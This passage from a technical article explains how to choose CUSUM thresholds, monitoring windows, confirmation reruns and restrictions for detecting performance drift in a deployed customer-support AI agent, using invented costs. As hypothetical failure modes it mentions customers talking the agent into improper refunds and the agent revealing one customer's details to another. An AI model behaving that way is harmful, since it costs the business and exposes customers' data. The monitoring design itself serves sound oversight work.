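Security teams also face attackers who look for gaps. Among the SigmaHQ exclusions that name a file or folder, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% just by choosing a suitable filename. A lenient threshold is more dangerous if customers are learning how to talk the agent into improper refunds than if the cause is ordinary drift, such as a broken search index, which doesn't adapt to the operator's thresholds.

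A lasting drift usually sets off more than one alarm. With the 67% threshold used earlier, an agent whose pass rate has fallen to 70% has a 68% chance of setting off a second alarm within a day of the first. After a false alarm, the chance of another within a day is only 4%. Responders who investigated only repeat alarms would therefore avoid nearly all the false ones. But they would take 62 hours on average to respond to the drop instead of 25, and by then an intruder may have finished a network attack.

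But behavioral alarms are harder to confirm. In the database attack, staff confirmed within an hour of cutting off the server that one of the downloaded files was malicious. To confirm that an agent's pass rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, the operator needs data from multiple sessions.

The operator could respond to each alarm by grading all 500 sessions in the next eight hours and confirming the drift only if fewer than 75% pass. A healthy agent would score that low about 0.3% of the time, and an agent with a true pass rate of 70% would do so 99% of the time. If all 20 scores behave like the pass rate, this second check raises the precision from 1.8% to almost 90%. It adds an eight-hour delay and about 25,000 grades a quarter. It removes only alarms caused by chance, so the operator still has to check the judge and the mix of requests.

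## How can a threshold and window be chosen for one agent?

Official guidance leaves most of the numbers to the operator. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, but the resulting NIST paper doesn't propose any. It lists how often to monitor as an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The paper also notes that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, so a universal threshold is unlikely.

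AWS recommends control charts and change-point detectors to find drift but gives no settings for them. The numbers it gives elsewhere, such as two to four weeks of baseline data, don't determine how often false alarms will occur. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues want monitoring plans to state their error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after release.

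The operator therefore has to work out the numbers for each agent. The dollar figures below are invented.

### The smallest drop worth acting on

For the support agent, the main harm is a customer whose problem stays unsolved. Suppose each failed session costs the shop $5 in staff time and lost business. Finding and repairing a fault costs about $4,000, and the operator wants a repair to pay for itself within a week. To meet that goal, the fault must be causing about 115 extra failed sessions a day, or almost 8% of the 1,500 daily sessions, so the smallest drop worth acting on is 8 points.

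With the judge's error rates used earlier, a true drop of 8 points appears as a 6-point drop in the score, so the operator has to design the alarm to detect a 6-point drop.

### Noise and the false alarm budget

Next, the operator measures the score over a period when the agent seemed stable. Suppose that over 60 days, or 180 windows, the window scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

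Sampling 50 sessions accounts for 5.7 of those points. Because variances add and standard deviations don't, the rest is about 2 points of noise that affects whole windows, such as the judge giving lower scores on some nights. Grading more sessions per window would not remove this noise.

A standard deviation estimated from 180 windows is usually within 10% of the true value. With two weeks of data, the error could easily be 20%, enough to make false alarms several times as frequent as planned.

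The false alarm budget depends on how many investigations the staff can carry out. Suppose they can do one a quarter for this score. A quarter has 270 windows, so the average run length between false alarms must be at least 270 windows.

### From the budget to a limit

A CUSUM suits a lasting drop of this size, which adds 3 failures per window, or one standard deviation. With the usual allowance of half the drop, or 1.5 failures, the running total changes by each window's failures minus 11.5.

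Siegmund's approximation, given earlier, converts the budget into a limit. An average run length of 270 windows requires a limit of 3.8 standard deviations, or 11.3 failures. Detecting a 6-point drop then takes about 8 windows on average.

If the staff had 20 such scores and could investigate five false alarms a quarter in total, each score would need an average run length of 1,080 windows. The limit would rise to 5.1 standard deviations, and detection would take almost a day longer.

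### What each limit costs

A limit that fits the budget may still be a poor choice if it lets a drift do too much damage. The operator can compare limits by their expected cost:

$$\text{cost per window} = \frac{F}{\text{ARL}} + r\,D\,c$$

$F$ is the cost of a false alarm, ARL is the average run length, $r$ is the expected number of drifts per window, $D$ is the average detection delay in windows, and $c$ is the cost of one window of undetected drift.

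An 8-point drop means 40 more failed sessions in each window of 500, so $c$ is $200. If a false alarm takes an engineer four hours at $100 an hour, it costs $400, as much as two windows of undetected drift. If the agent drifts once a quarter, $r$ is 1/270.

The table uses run lengths from SAS's *XCHART Statement* for a CUSUM that detects only declines. The last three columns give the loss per quarter, measured in windows of undetected drift.

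| Limit in standard deviations (failures) | Average run length | Average delay | Cost if a false alarm costs 2 windows | Cost if it costs 6 | Cost if it costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (9) | 118 windows | 6.4 windows | 11.0 | 20.2 | 43.1 |
| 4 (12) | 335 | 8.4 | **10.0** | 13.2 | 21.3 |
| 5 (15) | 931 | 10.4 | 11.0 | **12.1** | 15.0 |
| 6 (18) | 2,553 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 13.0 | **14.1** |

If a false alarm counts as two windows, the best of these limits is 4, or $2,000 a quarter. That limit also meets the budget, with about 0.8 false alarms a quarter.

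Raising the limit from 4 to 5 adds two windows of delay per drift and prevents about half a false alarm a quarter. The higher limit is cheaper if a false alarm costs more than about $780, the cost of 3.9 windows of undetected drift. If the agent drifted only once a year, the break-even point would fall to the cost of about one window, because the longer delay would occur less often.

The loss estimates can be rough. If each false alarm counts as a loss of two windows, the total loss with a limit of 3 or 5 is only about 10% higher than with a limit of 4. The loss grows much more when a sensitive limit is combined with slow investigations. If each false alarm took four working days, as one did at Mozilla, it would count as 16 windows, and the total loss would be three times as large with a limit of 3 as with a limit of 6.

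The same calculation can be used to decide whether to grade more sessions. Grading all 500 sessions in every window would cut the delay from about 8 windows to about 2 at the same false alarm rate. With one drift a quarter, that saves roughly $1,150 but takes 121,500 more grades, so it saves money overall only if a grade costs less than about a cent.

Quality engineers have made such calculations since the 1950s. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, describe a fuller formula from 1986 that also covers sampling, repairs and the time taken to find a fault. They show that this formula is only approximate for charts that carry evidence from one window to the next. In their tests on EWMA charts, its results differed from simulated costs by up to 20%, so they recommend simulation. The simpler formula above is also approximate, but neighboring limits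 differ so little that an error of this size would seldom lead to a bad choice.

An operator who can't estimate the cost of failed sessions can instead set a minimum average run length and a maximum delay. In *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024) look for designs that keep both cost and delay low within such limits. According to *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997), no analytical method for designing charts by cost was widely used in practice at the time.

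### Shiryaev's version of the tradeoff

Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, trace a Bayesian version of this tradeoff to papers that Shiryaev published in 1961 and 1963. It treats the start of the drift as random and minimizes

$$P(\text{alarm before the drift}) + \lambda \times \text{expected delay}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of one window of delay divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the chance that the drift begins is the same in every window, the best rule is the threshold on the probability of drift described earlier.

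For the support agent, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the formula makes it cheaper to raise a false alarm immediately than to wait for the drift. Under the formula, monitoring ends at the first alarm, so an immediate false alarm costs only $400, while detecting the drift eight windows late costs $1,600. In practice, the drift would still be to come after the false alarm, and the operator would have to restart the detector.

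Shiryaev's approach is more useful if the operator fixes the chance of a false alarm and minimizes the delay. Halme and Koivunen show that an alarm raised when the probability of drift reaches 90% has at most a 10% chance of coming too early, if the assumptions about the drift are right.

Polunchenko and colleagues also describe a version of the problem in which the change comes long after monitoring starts, following repeated false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the best rule for this version. It uses the same running sum as an e-detector whose bets match the expected drop.

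### Testing the alarm before use

The run lengths in the table assume independent, normally distributed scores. The operator can test the alarm on real scores by running it on past data from a stable period and counting the alarms, all of which are false.

A single replay gives only a rough estimate of the average run length. Six months of scores contain 540 windows, so a limit of 12 failures should produce one or two false alarms. If it produces two, the true value could be anywhere from about 75 to 2,200 windows.

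The operator can get a steadier estimate by splitting the history into weeks and drawing weeks at random to build thousands of artificial quarters. Keeping each week intact preserves the daily cycles and most of the correlation between neighboring windows. The artificial quarters can't include conditions that never occurred in those six months, such as a holiday season.

Suppose this gives an average run length of 250 windows instead of 335, which would be plausible for skewed failure counts. Raising the limit from 12 failures to 13 should bring the alarm back within budget and add less than one window to the delay.

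The operator measures the delay by adding drops of known size to the same history. For example, randomly changing 7.5% of the passes to failures lowers an 80% score to 74%. The operator starts the drop at several hundred points and counts the windows until each alarm. According to SAS's figures, a limit of 4 standard deviations should detect a 3-point drop in about 27 windows, a 6-point drop in about 8 and a 12-point drop in about 3.

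The measured delays may be slightly shorter, because the table assumes the running total is at zero when the drift begins. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, every method they compared was slowest when the change came at the start of monitoring.

Random changes imitate a fault that affects all sessions alike. The operator should also try a gradual decline and a decline that affects only disputes. A design that catches a sudden 6-point drop in three days might take weeks to catch a gradual decline of the same size.

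### A sensitive alarm followed by a rerun

A rerun on new sessions filters out most chance alarms, so the operator can make the first alarm more sensitive and call a person only if the rerun also triggers the alarm.

Suppose the first alarm has a limit of 3 standard deviations, or 9 failures. When it goes off, the judge grades every session in the next window, or over the next day. If fewer than 77% pass (halfway between 80% and 74%), the system calls an engineer. Otherwise the CUSUM restarts at zero.

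An unchanged agent would fail the one-window check about 13% of the time and the one-day check 2.6% of the time. These figures include the 2 points of noise that affect whole windows, which is why the longer check is much more reliable. The one-window check confirms a real 6-point drop in the score 86% of the time, and the one-day check confirms it 97% of the time.

| Rule | Average time between false calls | Average delay | Cost per quarter if a false call costs 2 windows | Cost if it costs 16 |
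|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm, limit 4 | 335 windows (112 days) | 8.4 windows | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Single alarm, limit 6 | 2,553 (2.3 years) | 12.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Limit 3, then one full window | about 900 (10 months) | 8.6 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| Limit 3, then one full day | about 4,600 (4 years) | 9.7 | 9.8 | 10.7 |

The one-window check makes just over a third as many false calls as a single alarm with a limit of 4, with nearly the same delay. If false calls do little harm, the rerun reduces losses only slightly. If they do a lot of harm, the one-day check reduces losses by about a quarter compared with the best single alarm. The checks need 1,000 to 3,000 extra grades a quarter, compared with 121,500 for grading everything all the time.

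*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012) describes a related rule with two thresholds. The lower one controls when to collect observations, and crossing the upper one triggers the alarm. In many cases, the operator can set the two independently, choosing the lower threshold to meet a limit on data collection and the upper one to meet a limit on false alarms.

The rerun has to use new sessions, because the ones that set off the alarm are a sample biased toward low scores. For this CUSUM, the windows leading up to a false alarm average about 6 points below the baseline, the same as after a real 6-point drop. Recalculating the pass rate from those windows would give about 74% and seem to confirm nearly every false alarm.

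Having people regrade the same sessions can show that the judge was too harsh, but not whether the agent merely had a run of hard cases.

### When to restrict the agent first

The operator should not have to wait for a rerun to respond to a collapse in the score. They could add a rule that if one window has 22 or more failures, staff must approve all refunds and an engineer is called immediately. If sessions are independent, an unchanged agent would trigger this rule about once in nine years, and somewhat more often with the extra noise. If the pass rate fell to 40%, the rule would trigger at the end of the first full window 99% of the time.

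The restriction can be narrow. If only refunds require approval, the agent can still answer questions about deliveries, so a false alarm does less damage than it would if the operator took the agent offline. The operator should decide in advance what ends the restriction, for example a day of fully graded sessions with a pass rate above 77%.

### An agent with ten sessions a day

Some agents handle far fewer sessions. Suppose an agent prepares ten insurance approvals a day, its normal pass rate is 80%, and one false alarm a quarter is acceptable. Even if someone grades every session, there are only 900 results a quarter.

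Filling a window of 50 would take five days, so the operator should update the CUSUM after each session. The ISO standard for CUSUM charts, as iTeh summarizes it, covers data that arrive one at a time. With a chart tuned to the size of the drop, detection would take about 15 days for a 6-point drop, 8 days for a 10-point drop and 3 days for a 20-point drop.

Whether such an alarm is worth having depends on what a failure costs. If each failure costs $5, a 20-point drop costs $10 a day, and almost any investigation would cost more than it saved. If each failure delays a patient's treatment and costs $500, a 10-point drop costs $500 a day.

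Test tasks can make up for a lack of live sessions. If the agent runs the same 50 tasks every night and the score varies by 4 points between reruns, a CUSUM with one false alarm a quarter would catch a 6-point drop in just over three nights. The test tasks would miss faults that affect only real requests, but with ten live sessions a day, a person could read them all and might find such a fault on the first day.

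### A grave but rare behavior

Suppose the support agent reveals one customer's details to another in one of every 10,000 sessions, and each case costs the shop $10,000.

An incident rule has to cover every session, so the operator could check all 135,000 sessions in a quarter automatically and have a person read every flagged one. If the check catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, it will flag about 11 real cases and 135 harmless sessions, a precision of only 7%. Reading all the flagged sessions at ten minutes each takes 24 hours and costs about $225 per real case found. That makes the low precision well worth accepting for incidents, though it would be unacceptable for an alarm on a small drop in the pass rate.

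Restricting the agent before anyone has confirmed the case can also make sense. Pausing it for an hour affects about 63 sessions. If each affected session costs $5, the pause costs about $315, which is worthwhile if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing another $10,000 case. Blocking only the agent's access to customer records would cost less.

For some harms, each extra window of delay does more damage than the last, for instance when customers share a trick for getting improper refunds. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's modified CUSUM for this situation, which adds a constant to the running total at every step. If the harm per window grows by 10% each window, a ten-window delay does as much harm as 16 windows at the initial rate, and a 20-window delay as much as 57. For the support agent's CUSUM, the constant would lower the allowance from 1.5 failures to about 1.2, and the operator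 would have to raise the limit to keep false alarms as rare as before. The alarm would then respond better to weak but persistent signs of change.

### An expiry date for the design

All these settings depend on the agent's behavior, which keeps changing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that test evidence can go out of date even without a declared update. For example, an agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently a few weeks later. They recommend setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

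For the support agent, one such condition is a change in the number of graded sessions. If the judge starts grading 100 sessions per window and the settings stay the same, a healthy agent will average 20 failures. The running total will then rise by 8.5 per window and typically set off the alarm in the second window.

The operator should also stop relying on the design if it produces too many false alarms. If 0.8 false alarms are expected per quarter, four or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. After a quarter with that many, the operator should measure the noise again before changing the limit.
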